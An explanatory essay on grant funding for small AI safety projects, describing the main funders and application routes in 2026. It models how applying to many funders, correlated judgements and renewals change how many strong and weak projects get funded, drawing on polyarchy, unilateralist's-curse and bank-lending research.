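# Reapplying to many small funders and the survival of weak AI safety projects

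## Who funds small AI safety projects, and what does a rejection mean?

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Philanthropists pay for much of it, with grants ranging from a hundred dollars for one person to more than a hundred million for one organisation. Applicants for the smaller grants are mostly individual researchers, new organisations and existing groups with a new idea. If one funder turns them down, they can reapply, which means taking the project, changed or unchanged, to another funder. Reapplying can rescue good work that the first funder misjudged, but it can also keep a weak project going, meaning one whose expected results do not justify its cost. Which happens more often depends on how many funders there are, how independently they judge, and the reason for the earlier refusal.

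A funder here is any foundation, fund, individual donor or regrantor that decides on grants. A regrantor is a person who receives a budget from a donor or platform and uses their own judgement to make grants from it.

### Where the money is

Manifund, itself one of the smaller AI safety funders, keeps a running digest of the field's funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The 1 November 2026 edition gives these figures.

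| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Way in for a small project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B | Mostly finds grants itself; a few open calls |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | no figure | $200M | Occasional calls, none open |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M | Rolling application |
| Macroscopic | $30M | no figure | $100M | Email, mostly without reply |
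| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | no figure | $40M | No application |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M | Occasional calls, none open |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 projects | $8M | Public proposal at any time |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M (as its predecessor) | 20 | $4M | Rolling application |
| BlueDot Impact | close to 0 | close to 0 | $11M | Rolling application |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | $45M | Rolling application |
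| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | $250M | None |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | no figure | $100M | None |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | no figure | about $10M | Rolling application |

Many of these numbers are best guesses from public information, and the rows overlap. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, for example, so some money is counted under both. Coefficient's billion for 2026 covers catastrophic risks in general. Its public database also omits some large grants and changes retroactively. The 2025 total for one of its two relevant funds fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks.

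Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It accounts for about 70% of the 2025 funding in the table. Six funders take general applications: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, roughly 8% of the table's total for that year.

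### How a small project applies

The simplest option is a fund that accepts applications at any time. EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism, launched one, the Transformative AI Fund, in August 2026 for early-stage work by individuals and organisations. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, with few above $300,000. The stated wait is six to eight weeks, though the application form currently warns of longer delays.

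BlueDot Impact, which began in 2022 as a training organisation, is quicker and works on a smaller scale. Its rapid grants provide up to $20,000 for work on AI safety or biosecurity. The form takes about 15 minutes, and decisions take five days on average. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 of these grants, averaging about $3,000. Its larger programmes offer up to $200,000 to people moving into the field full-time and to founders of new projects. BlueDot's *Grants* gives an undated running total of 19 seed grants to founders, worth $1.5 million. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin asks for one to three pages and a CV, and aims to respond within 21 days.

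The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightcone Commons use a more elaborate method, the S-process, in which several evaluators rank projects and funders choose whose rankings to follow. As Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons*, each evaluator sets an order for spending money. Project A gets money until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar for project B, then both get money until they are no better than C, and so on until the money runs out. Each funder sets a similar order for evaluators, projects, or a mixture of the two. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the amount the less enthusiastic one will pay, and the other covers the rest.

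Suppose one funder brings $3 million to the round and would give a project up to $100,000, while another brings $1 million and would give up to $150,000. The first funder pays $75,000 of the project's first $100,000, and the second pays $25,000. The second then adds $50,000, so the project receives $150,000, even if it asked for $200,000. No funder or evaluator in Lightcone Commons can block another's grant.

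SFF's rounds are slow. In 2026, applications for the main round closed on 22 April and recommendations came out on 30 September. For faster decisions, SFF has around 40 "Speculators", who act as regrantors with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. SFF reports that over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Because applicants usually need one of these grants to enter a round, the figure is not a success rate for everyone who applied. Lightcone Commons dropped that requirement and has its own "direct grantors", who can fund a project immediately. If the next round allocates money to that project, the first part of that money refills the grantor's budget.

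On Manifund, applicants post a proposal in public, and regrantors or ordinary donors can pay for all or part of it. One proposal, for a feature film about humanity gradually losing influence to AI, raised $100,000, which Manifund lists as $97,000 from the regrantor Gavin Leech and $3,000 from Austin Chen, the platform's founder. A newer venture, grantmaking.ai, tried a similarly open process with a panel of reviewers. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026) announced a first round of $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and argued that large institutions struggle to evaluate grants of this size at reasonable cost. Manifund handled the payments, and individuals could apply without a legal entity. The round closed in July 2026 after funding 33 of 581 applications. Brooks had hoped to grant about $1 million a month if it went well, but by November nobody had announced a second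 round.

The largest funders mostly seek out projects themselves. Coefficient Giving does keep calls open for training programmes, events and other field-building, and makes decisions within three months. It also invites would-be founders to ask for $200,000 or more. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, accepts proposals by email but leaves most of them unanswered. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. If a small project has received no money from these funders, they have usually not evaluated it.

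### Why one refusal weighs more on a large organisation

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving disclosed a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical AI safety organisation. That is at least $35 million a year, more than half of what SFF recommended across all 115 grants of its 2026 main round. If Coefficient declined to renew a grant of that size, no fund with an open application form could replace it. Open Philanthropy described a similar imbalance in an earlier call for proposals on AI governance. It said the other philanthropists it advised each gave far less to the issue than it did, and were interested in only a narrow subset of the grants it recommended.

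A researcher who needs $40,000 has more options than a large organisation. That is about what the average project on Manifund received in 2025, and most of the open funders make grants of that size. At two of them, any one of SFF's Speculators or Manifund's regrantors can also approve a grant without persuading the others. A small project can therefore be rejected by its first two choices of funder and still find the money, whereas one funder's refusal can leave a large organisation without the money it needs.

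However, some of these funders share donors and evaluators, so an applicant who applies to all of them gets fewer independent opinions than applications. Moskovitz's money funds Coefficient Giving, $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round and part of Lightcone Commons' first round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other large contributor to both rounds. He was the only funder when twelve evaluators advised SFF in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Two of those evaluators, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, now also evaluate for Lightcone Commons, as does Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund. The same person may therefore evaluate an applicant at more than one funder.

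Applying widely also takes work. Brooks describes applicants filling in slightly different forms for five funding sources. Robertson (2026), in *New AI safety funding newsletter*, reports that several project leaders complained about keeping track of funders and their deadlines. Both men were launching something to fix the problem they described, and neither says how many applications a typical project makes.

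### How the choice of funders grew

AI safety projects have only recently had a variety of funders. When the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017, few others made grants in the field, one of its managers recalled in August 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The LTFF went on to make more than 820 grants worth about $35 million, giving $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024. In 2025 it recorded only 20 grants, worth $1.2 million. By then other funders had set up large programmes for technical research, policy, career changes and field-building.

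The managers closed the LTFF partly because they had other work they thought was more valuable, and partly because they doubted that full-time grantmaking gives people a deep understanding of the field. Grants to individuals and for-profit companies, and grants for work close to policy, also created legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. The managers chose not to hand the name to a new team because they thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. About $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, which took over the open applications that applicants had agreed to share. The other $0.9 million went towards starting the Transformative AI Fund, which had not published any grants by 1 November 2026.

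Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* announces the closure of another fund, which had granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors since August 2022. Longview says that a public fund needs sustained attention and that its own strength is advising major donors. Both closures affected Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity and had relied on these two funds to spend the money in its own fund for catastrophic risks. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Giving What We Can's staff approached eight possible replacements and found one ready for evaluation, so some of the money will wait until 2027.

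New funders arrived over the same months. Lightcone Commons opened in July 2026 and GTR's fund in September, while BlueDot went from almost no grants to more than a thousand. A list of funders compiled in early 2025 would now be out of date.

### What a funder refuses, and why

Every funder has a funding bar, the lowest expected value at which it will make a grant. Funders often don't write this bar down, and it changes with the amount of money available. SFF planned to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its 2026 main round but recommended $63 million. Presumably some of the grantees would have received nothing in a round of the planned size, even with the same applications and evaluators.

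Funders also turn down projects they like. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grants programme, which covers much more than AI safety, funded 42 of 654 applications. The organisers told the rest that many had great ideas they could not support because of conflicts of interest, lack of money, or lack of capacity to evaluate them properly. At grantmaking.ai, reviewers endorsed 91 applications and the round funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got no grant. The LTFF manager admits in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the host charity's operational limits shaped what he or she would consider. An outsider who knows only that a funder said no cannot tell whether the funder had a low opinion of the project or rejected it for one of these other reasons.

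The meaning of a rejection also depends on what the funder declined to do. A funder that refuses a first grant is judging the plan and the applicants' past work, since the project has no results yet. The refusal is based on a forecast, and if nobody else funds the project, it may never start and nobody will learn whether the forecast was right.

A renewal is a further grant to a project that has already had one. A funder considering a renewal can look at what the earlier money produced, so a refusal rests on better evidence than a first rejection does. A refusal also usually does more harm, because people may lose their salaries and half-finished work may stop. Renewal is also the point at which a funder can end a failing agenda, meaning a line of research that has produced too little for the money and time it has had to justify more. When a fund closes, though, its grantees lose their funder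 whether or not their work is failing. Former LTFF grantees who want to continue must now persuade other funders, some of whom will be seeing the work for the first time, even though no one has judged that work inadequate.

A partial grant is harder to interpret. The S-process routinely produces them, because the amount depends on how far down each funder's order of priorities the money reaches. A project that can shrink may be able to do half the work with half the money, but a partial grant may amount to a refusal if the project can't be scaled down. EA Funds observes that funding for very small projects is often all-or-nothing, and that a first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot runs. A small grant can also serve as a recommendation to other funders. Chen called his $3,000 for the film a "small initial offer" and gave his reasons in public, where other funders could read them.

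## How do more chances to apply change which projects get funded?

Suppose a project needs one grant, and each of n funders independently accepts it with probability q. All n refuse with probability (1 − q)^n, so at least one accepts with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. A project with a 10% chance at each funder has a 19% chance of being funded with two funders and a 65% chance with ten. The chance is the same whether the applicant goes to them one after another or all at once.

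The formula applies to both strong and weak projects, so extra funders help both, though not equally. Suppose one applicant in five has a strong project, meaning one whose expected results justify its cost, and the rest have weak ones. Each funder accepts a strong project with probability 0.40 and a weak one with probability 0.05. A single funder would then accept 12% of applicants, about double the rate at grantmaking.ai or ACX Grants. The table shows what happens to 100 applicants who keep applying until a funder accepts them or they run out of funders.

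| Funders | Weak project's chance | Strong project's chance | Weak grantees (of 80) | Strong grantees (of 20) | Strong share of grantees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 67% |
| 2 | 10% | 64% | 7.8 | 12.8 | 62% |
| 3 | 14% | 78% | 11.4 | 15.7 | 58% |
| 5 | 23% | 92% | 18.1 | 18.4 | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 99% | 32.1 | 19.9 | 38% |
| 20 | 64% | nearly 100% | 51.3 | 20.0 | 28% |

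The share of strong projects falls because strong projects get funded early and leave the pool. A second funder supports 4.8 strong projects and 3.8 weak ones that the first refused. A tenth funder, choosing from what the other nine refused, supports about one strong project for every 31 weak ones.

Ten funders support 12 more strong projects than one funder does, but also 28 more weak ones, which lowers the share of strong projects. Whether this is better or worse overall depends on how much a strong project is worth and how much a weak one costs.

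### One yes or two

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure combines the mistakes of the people in it. It compares a polyarchy, where any one of several decision-makers can accept a project, with a hierarchy, where every level must agree. Sah and Stiglitz were thinking of markets and bureaucracies, but a set of separate grantmakers is also a polyarchy, and a foundation whose board must approve each staff recommendation is a hierarchy.

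In a draft of the same article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) considered two evaluators who each accept a project with probability p. A hierarchy accepts the project with probability p², and a polyarchy accepts it with probability p + (1 − p)p, or 2p − p². The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2p(1 − p), which is positive unless evaluators are certain to accept the project or certain to reject it. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones, whatever the cutoff between good and bad.

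In the running example, two funders acting as a polyarchy support 12.8 strong projects and 7.8 weak ones. If both had to agree, they would support 3.2 strong projects and 0.2 weak ones. Nearly all the grantees would then be strong, but about 17 of the 20 strong applicants would go unfunded.

The difference between the structures, 2p(1 − p), is also the probability that the two evaluators disagree. Both structures accept a project that gets two yeses and reject one that gets two noes, so they differ only over split decisions. If a fraction α of projects are good, each good one gains z₁, each bad one loses z₂, and evaluators accept them with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the polyarchy does better when

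α z₁ p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α) z₂ p₂(1 − p₂).

The left side is half the expected gain from good projects with split decisions, and the right side is half the expected loss from bad ones. When good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, one yes should be enough to fund a project if evaluators are more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. In the running example, 9.6 strong applicants and 7.6 weak ones get split decisions. Requiring only one yes is therefore better unless the loss from funding a weak project is more than 1.26 times the gain from funding a strong one.

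Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the comparison to any number of evaluators and asked how many a polyarchy should have. Another funder is worth adding as long as the extra strong projects it funds gain more than the extra weak ones lose. In the running example, the best number of funders is two if a strong project gains as much as a weak one loses, seven if it gains ten times as much, and twelve if it gains a hundred times as much. A donor who expects a few grants to produce most of the value therefore has a reason to want many funders, even if most of their extra grants achieve little.

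Evaluation costs reduce the best number of funders. A weak project that applies to the ten funders in turn goes through eight evaluations on average, and a strong one goes through 2.5. The 100 applicants need about 690 evaluations in total, 93% of them for weak projects. Suppose a weak project wastes a $40,000 grant and a strong one produces $400,000 more than it costs. Including a cost of $2,000 per evaluation then lowers the best number of funders from seven to five.

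If projects apply to funders one at a time and each funder takes seven weeks to decide, the average strong project spends about four months under evaluation. Applying to all ten at once avoids this delay but raises the number of evaluations from 690 to 1,000.

### When funders raise their bars

In these figures, each funder's bar stays the same as the number of funders grows. Ten funders would then make more than four times as many grants as one, so they would need more than four times the money. If the total budget stayed the same, they would have to raise their bars.

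Stricter bars can have a large effect. Suppose each funder's estimate of a project contains a normally distributed random error, and ten funders together can afford only the 12 grants that one funder made before. Each would have to set a bar that only about 7% of strong projects and 0.2% of weak ones pass. About 10 of the 12 grants would then go to strong projects, compared with 8 with a single funder, because a project would have to look outstanding to at least one funder and weak projects rarely do. The advantage would shrink if funders sometimes made very large mistakes, because more weak projects would look outstanding.

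Sah and Stiglitz also found that evaluators in a polyarchy have reason to be stricter than those in a hierarchy. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will check the projects it approves and that another firm has already rejected some of the projects it sees, while someone at the bottom of a hierarchy knows that a colleague will check every project they pass. In one example with equal gains and losses, evaluators chose their own bars, and the polyarchy did better whenever fewer than half of the projects were good. With fixed bars, a worse mix of projects had put the polyarchy at a disadvantage. When evaluators could raise their bars, the polyarchy could reject more bad projects and still give rejected projects another chance.

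The total money available for AI safety projects grew in 2026 along with the number of funds. Funders therefore did not have to raise their bars as more funds opened, so the share of strong projects could still fall as it does in the table.

### When funders think alike

Funders who share evaluators, donors or views will not judge projects independently. If one of them misjudges a project, the others are more likely to make the same mistake.

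One way to represent this correlated judgement is to give each weak project its own chance of acceptance. The average is still 5%, but most weak projects have almost no chance with any funder, while a few have something that appeals to funders generally, such as a well-known adviser or a fashionable subject. If these chances follow a beta distribution, the number of acceptances per project follows a beta-binomial distribution. With parameters 0.1 and 1.9, the mean chance is 0.1/(0.1 + 1.9), or 0.05, and the correlation between any two funders' decisions is 1/(0.1 + 1.9 + 1), or one third.

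With that correlation, a weak project that one funder has approved has a 37% chance of approval from another. A weak project that one funder has refused has a 3.3% chance with the next, and after nine refusals its chance with the tenth is only 0.9%. The chance falls even if no funder knows what the others decided, because a project refused many times probably appeals to few funders. The probability that all ten refuse is 0.95 × 0.967 × 0.975 and so on up to 0.991, which comes to 0.815. The weak project therefore has about an 18.5% chance of finding a grant, less than half the 40% it would have if the funders' decisions were independent.

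The same correlation also lowers a strong project's chance of being funded from 99% to 84%, so about three of the 20 strong applicants get nothing from any of the ten funders. Funders who share a blind spot can all reject the same strong project, which independent funders would almost never do.

For both kinds of project, applying to ten funders with this degree of correlation gives about the same chance of funding as applying to four independent ones. If the funders always agreed, applying to ten would give the same chance as applying to one. The value of one third is an illustration, not an estimate for AI safety.

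### When one grant is not enough

A project that needs $120,000 may have to collect three grants of $40,000. Sah and Stiglitz analysed the same requirement for a committee of n people, at least k of whom must say yes. If each person says yes independently with probability q, the probability that exactly j say yes is C(n, j) q^j (1 − q)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. The project's chance of success is the sum of these probabilities from j = k to j = n.

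If at least three of ten funders must approve a project, a weak project has a 1.2% chance of being funded and a strong one has an 83% chance. The group of ten then supports twice as many strong projects as a single funder would, and less than a quarter as many weak ones. A weak project can get one yes by luck but seldom gets three, while a strong one can be refused by seven funders and still be funded. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) goes further and argues that enough evaluators, suitably arranged, could make perfect decisions even if each one was fallible, provided they did better than chance. The obstacle is the cost of using that many evaluators.

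Three yeses is also the best threshold in this example if funding a strong project does as much good as funding a weak one does harm. Among the 100 applicants, 2.4 strong projects and 6.0 weak ones get exactly two yeses, so lowering the threshold to two would do more harm than good. At exactly three yeses, the numbers are 4.3 strong and 0.8 weak. If funding a strong project does ten times as much good as funding a weak one does harm, two yeses should be enough. One yes out of ten is enough only if that ratio exceeds 31.

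Correlation removes much of this protection, because a weak project that appeals to one funder is more likely to appeal to three. The table includes both complications and uses a correlation of one third for both weak and strong projects.

| Rule with ten funders | Weak project's chance | Strong project's chance | Weak grantees (of 80) | Strong grantees (of 20) | Strong share of grantees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
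| One yes, independent | 40% | 99% | 32.1 | 19.9 | 38% |
| One yes, correlated | 18.5% | 84% | 14.8 | 16.8 | 53% |
| Three yeses, independent | 1.2% | 83% | 0.9 | 16.7 | 95% |
| Three yeses, correlated | 7% | 61% | 5.8 | 12.1 | 67% |

When funders think alike, 50% more strong projects get funded under the three-yes rule than when one funder decides alone, but they make up the same share of all funded projects.

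A grant with several contributors hasn't necessarily passed such a test. One regrantor paid for nearly all of the Manifund film grant, and in the S-process a single enthusiastic funder can supply most of the money. If later donors copy an earlier one, three contributions may reflect only one judgement.

### What applying costs, and what changes between attempts

The n in the formula is the number of funders an applicant approaches. Someone who gives up after three refusals has three chances, even if there are ten funders. Sah and Stiglitz counted the cost of evaluating projects but not the effort of applying. That effort can affect who is still applying when the later funders decide.

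Suppose a grant is worth $10,000 more to an applicant than what they would otherwise be doing, and each application takes $1,000 worth of their time. A strong applicant expects to gain $4,000 from an application, so it is worth making, but a weak one expects to gain only $500, which is less than their time is worth. If applicants knew whether they were strong or weak, the weak ones would not apply, and ten funders would support nearly every strong project and no weak ones.

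Applicants usually don't know whether they are strong or weak. Someone who knows only that one applicant in five is strong would put their chance with the first funder at 12%, making that application worth $1,200. After one refusal, they would put their chance with the next funder at just under 10%, and a second application would no longer be worth $1,000. Strong and weak applicants would therefore both stop after one attempt, and the other nine funders would make no difference. A form as short as BlueDot's removes this problem, but it also gives weak applicants little reason to stop.

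The share of grantees who are strong depends on which applicants keep applying. If strong applicants try all ten funders while weak ones stop after two, 72% of grantees are strong. If strong applicants have better alternatives and leave after two refusals while weak ones try all ten, only 29% are strong. Confidence, savings and a lack of other job offers can all keep someone applying, and none of these reliably indicates a good project.

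Applicants can also learn to write more persuasive proposals between attempts without improving the project. If a weak project has a 5% chance with the first funder, and that chance rises by one percentage point after each refusal, it reaches 14% with the tenth. The project's overall chance of being funded is then 63%, compared with 40% if the chance had stayed at 5% each time.

Now suppose that each refusal instead gives a weak project a one-in-ten chance of becoming strong, perhaps because the applicant drops a bad experiment or finds a better collaborator. After all ten funders have decided, 35 of the 80 applicants who began with weak projects have improved them and received a grant, while 22 have received one for a project that is still weak. Including the applicants whose projects were strong from the start, 72% of grantees now have strong projects, up from 67% with one funder. Both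 rates of improvement are invented, but they show that the effect of reapplying depends on whether a refusal leads to a better project or only a better proposal.

### When a project could do harm

The only loss from the weak projects discussed so far is the money and time that people spend on them. A harmful project is expected to make things worse, for instance by publishing a method that helps people build a biological weapon. Extra funders can be much more dangerous when harmful projects apply.

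*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the underlying problem. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic person decides, so the group takes harmful actions too often. In one of the paper's examples, the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and had not. Austin thought a few would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

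In their model, each of N people estimates the value of an action and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is independent of the other people's errors and equally likely to be positive or negative. If the true value is negative, each person wrongly judges it positive with some probability p. The probability that at least one person acts is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for a project that applies to N funders.

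If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance of mistakenly acting. The chance that at least one person acts is 58% with five people and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues say this chance passes 50% at four people, though the exact figure for four is 49.9%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. The average estimate in a large group would be close to the true value, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and it tends to be further above the true value in a larger group.

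Extra funders also make a merely weak project more likely to be funded, but that mistake costs less. In the earlier example, a strong project produces $400,000 more than it costs and a weak one wastes $40,000. Going from one funder to ten adds about $4.8 million in gains from strong projects and $1.1 million in losses from weak ones, for a net gain of about $3.7 million. But if three of the 80 weak projects would each cause $4 million of damage, and funders are as likely to accept them as the others, ten funders would be worse than one. The nine extra funders would raise each harmful project's chance of going ahead by 35 percentage points, adding $4.2 million of expected damage.

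A useless project mostly wastes its funder's own money, and perhaps researchers' time, and the funder can stop paying when the grant ends. A harmful project can hurt people who had no say in the decision, as well as funders who turned it down, and the funder may be unable to undo the damage. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is milder when people can reverse an action, though doing so may still waste resources.

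A moderately harmful project can do more expected damage than a much worse one, because it is more likely to go ahead. When ten people decide in this model, an action with a value of −3 goes ahead only 1.3% of the time, because almost everyone can see that it is bad. An action with a value of −0.1 nearly always goes ahead but does little damage. Expected damage is highest at a value of around −1.2, where the harm is serious but people's errors are still large enough for someone to miss it.

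Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". People in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They suggest three ways of doing so:

- People can share their information and reasoning before deciding. This may not produce agreement, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous to share.
- Each person can ask what the action would be worth if theirs were the most optimistic estimate in the group, and act only if it still looked good. In one example, with standard normal values and errors, a person should require an estimate above 0.54 when two people can act and above 1 when four can.
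- People can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following existing rules or a majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, though it would leave everyone exposed to that person's mistakes.

One objection is that progress has often come from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They accept that it is unclear whether following their principle throughout history would have made things better. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, treats this as a concession that the historical record does not support them. This slightly overstates their concession, since they also suggest that people may remember successful mavericks more easily than failed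 ones. They add that acting alone could have done good overall because people in the past were too deferential for other reasons. If so, the case for conformity is stronger where that deference has faded.

In grantmaking, the principle suits projects that might be dangerous much better than ordinary ones. If a project in the running example needed approval from a majority of ten funders, only 17% of strong projects would get money, fewer than if one funder decided alone. Most of those rejections would have nothing to do with danger. Funders could instead vote on whether a project is likely to do harm, and each could then choose whether to fund the projects that pass.

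Giving every funder a veto would create the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any one person can block an action, the most pessimistic person decides. If each of ten funders independently had a 10% chance of wrongly seeing danger in a strong project, at least one would block it 65% of the time.

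## Do many funders make a failing project harder to end, or easier?

A project that has had one grant usually needs another. If its current funder refuses, it can apply to others, so having many funders may keep failing projects going. Economists have argued the opposite about lending, that a lender with little money can refuse to pay a second time, while a rich one will rescue projects it regrets funding. Which argument fits a given project depends largely on whether one new funder can replace the old one.

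### Surviving one renewal after another

Suppose the funders in the running example judge renewals exactly as they judge new applications, and a project continues if any one of them accepts it. With one funder, a weak project passes three renewals in a row about once in 8,000 attempts. With ten, it passes a single renewal 40% of the time and three in a row about 6% of the time. With twenty, those figures rise to 64% and 26%. The table follows the same 100 applicants through a first grant and three renewals.

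| Funders | Weak project passes one renewal | Weak project passes three in a row | Weak projects left (of 80) | Strong projects left (of 20) | Strong share of those left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 0.01% | 0.0 | 0.5 | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% | 0.2 | 14.5 | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 6% | 2.1 | 19.5 | 90% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 13.5 | 20.0 | 60% |

Extra funders prolong weak projects, but each renewal also tests a project again. With ten funders, strong projects make up 38% of those that get a first grant and 90% of those still running after three renewals. The single funder ends every weak project quickly but also drops nearly all the strong ones.

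Funders should do better than this at renewal, because they have more evidence by then. If that evidence cut each funder's chance of accepting a weak project from 5% to 2%, at least one of ten funders would renew it 18% of the time, and it would pass three renewals in a row less than 1% of the time.

Correlated judgement, by contrast, makes weak projects that get a first grant harder to end, unless poor results change funders' minds. With the correlation of one third used earlier, fewer weak projects get a first grant, but most of those that do have something that appeals to funders in general. If that appeal lasts, 8.2 of the 80 still have money after three renewals, four times as many as with independent funders.

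### Evidence from bank loans

Lenders face a similar problem, since a borrower rejected by one bank can apply to another. *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) models banks that test applicants imperfectly and independently. As the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one test, and the average borrower becomes less likely to repay. Each bank also has a reason to charge slightly less interest than its rivals, because the cheapest bank attracts better borrowers. A grantmaker charges no interest, but quick decisions or larger grants might give it a similar advantage if they make it the first choice of strong applicants.

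Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, looked for this effect in American data. He compared the share of loans written off as losses by nearly 3,000 established banks in more than 300 metropolitan areas at the end of 1990. The average was about 1%, and it was 0.001 percentage points higher for each additional bank in an area. The increase per bank is tiny, but the areas had between 4 and 311 banks.

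A second version of the analysis, which fitted the data better, allowed each extra bank to matter less than the one before, as would happen if borrowers gave up after several refusals. Going from five banks to six raised the loss rate by 2.7 basis points, and going from nine to ten raised it by 1.6. Doubling the number of banks from five to ten therefore adds about 10 basis points, or a tenth of the average loss rate. By comparison, going from five funders to ten in the running example increases the share of first grants that go to weak projects by about a quarter.

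Shaffer also examined new banks, which receive applications from all the applicants that older banks have rejected. In quarterly data on American commercial banks from 1986 to 1995, loss rates were 60% below average in a bank's first year, when few of its loans had had time to fail. They were between 81% and 102% above average from the third year to the sixth, and stayed significantly above average until the tenth. Inexperience could also explain the higher losses, though Shaffer points out that regulators require new banks to hire experienced staff for key positions. AI safety funds that opened in 2026 may also have received a backlog of applications that older funds had refused.

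These results are suggestive at best. The regressions explain less than 2% of the variation in loss rates, and Shaffer acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of repeated applications from other explanations, such as banks lowering their standards to compete. The number of banks had a significant effect on losses from commercial loans but not from consumer loans. One possible reason is that banks check consumers against the same credit records, so a second bank is less likely to miss a problem that the first one found.

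In his model, repeated attempts can also undo much of the benefit of good screening. If 20 banks each classify 90% of good borrowers and 90% of bad ones correctly, a bad borrower who tries all 20 has an 88% chance of getting a loan. A single shared test that each borrower could take only once would produce the same loss rate with just 53% accuracy. But it would turn away 47% of good borrowers, while almost all of them would get a loan from one of 20 separate banks.

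Higher losses for banks don't necessarily mean the extra lending did harm. Household incomes grew faster in areas with more banks, by 10 to 13 basis points over ten years for each additional bank, though Shaffer could not show that lending caused this growth. He notes that a bank bears much of the loss when a risky business fails but gets only its interest when one does very well, while society shares in both the losses and the large gains. Philanthropists who hope for a few large successes are in the same position as society.

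The model behind these findings holds each bank's accuracy fixed. In another theoretical paper, *Screening, Bidding, and the Loan Market Tightness*, banks decide whether to screen. If screening is cheap, adding banks can make each one so much less likely to screen that fewer banks actively compete to lend. Similarly, a grant funder that expects to see mostly other funders' rejects might stop reading unsolicited applications, so adding funders would not necessarily lead to more evaluations.

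All of this concerns which borrowers get a loan in the first place. But having many lenders may be better when a lender has to decide whether to keep funding a project that has already disappointed it.

### Why a rich lender pays twice

A project that costs 1 now and 1 later and returns 1.5 at the end loses 0.5 overall, so it should not start. But once a lender has mistakenly paid the first 1, stopping would lose all of it, while paying another 1 to get 1.5 would reduce the total loss to 0.5. The lender therefore has a good reason to finish the project.

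Applicants who expect someone to rescue a project when it runs out of money have less reason to avoid starting bad ones. This expectation is called a soft budget constraint. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described it in socialist economies, where firms expected the state to cover their losses. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains how it can arise without political pressure, and how dividing the money among several lenders can remove it.

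In their model, each applicant knows whether her project is quick or slow, but the lender does not. Both kinds need one unit of money to start. A quick project finishes with that unit and makes a profit. A slow one produces nothing until it gets a second unit, and then returns less than the two units it cost. The applicant gains reputation or experience if her project is completed, but if the lender stops it halfway, she ends up worse off than if she had never started. Someone with a slow project will therefore apply only if she expects a second payment.

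A lender with two units will make the second payment whenever the finished project is worth more than 1. It would like to announce in advance that it never pays twice, because that would discourage slow projects from applying. But applicants would not believe this, because once a project needed a second payment, both the lender and the applicant would gain from breaking the promise.

A lender with only one unit of money needs an outsider to provide the second. The first lender can make success more likely by supervising the project closely, but the outsider can't see how closely it supervises. The outsider must also take part of the proceeds to get its money back on average, which gives the first lender less reason to supervise.

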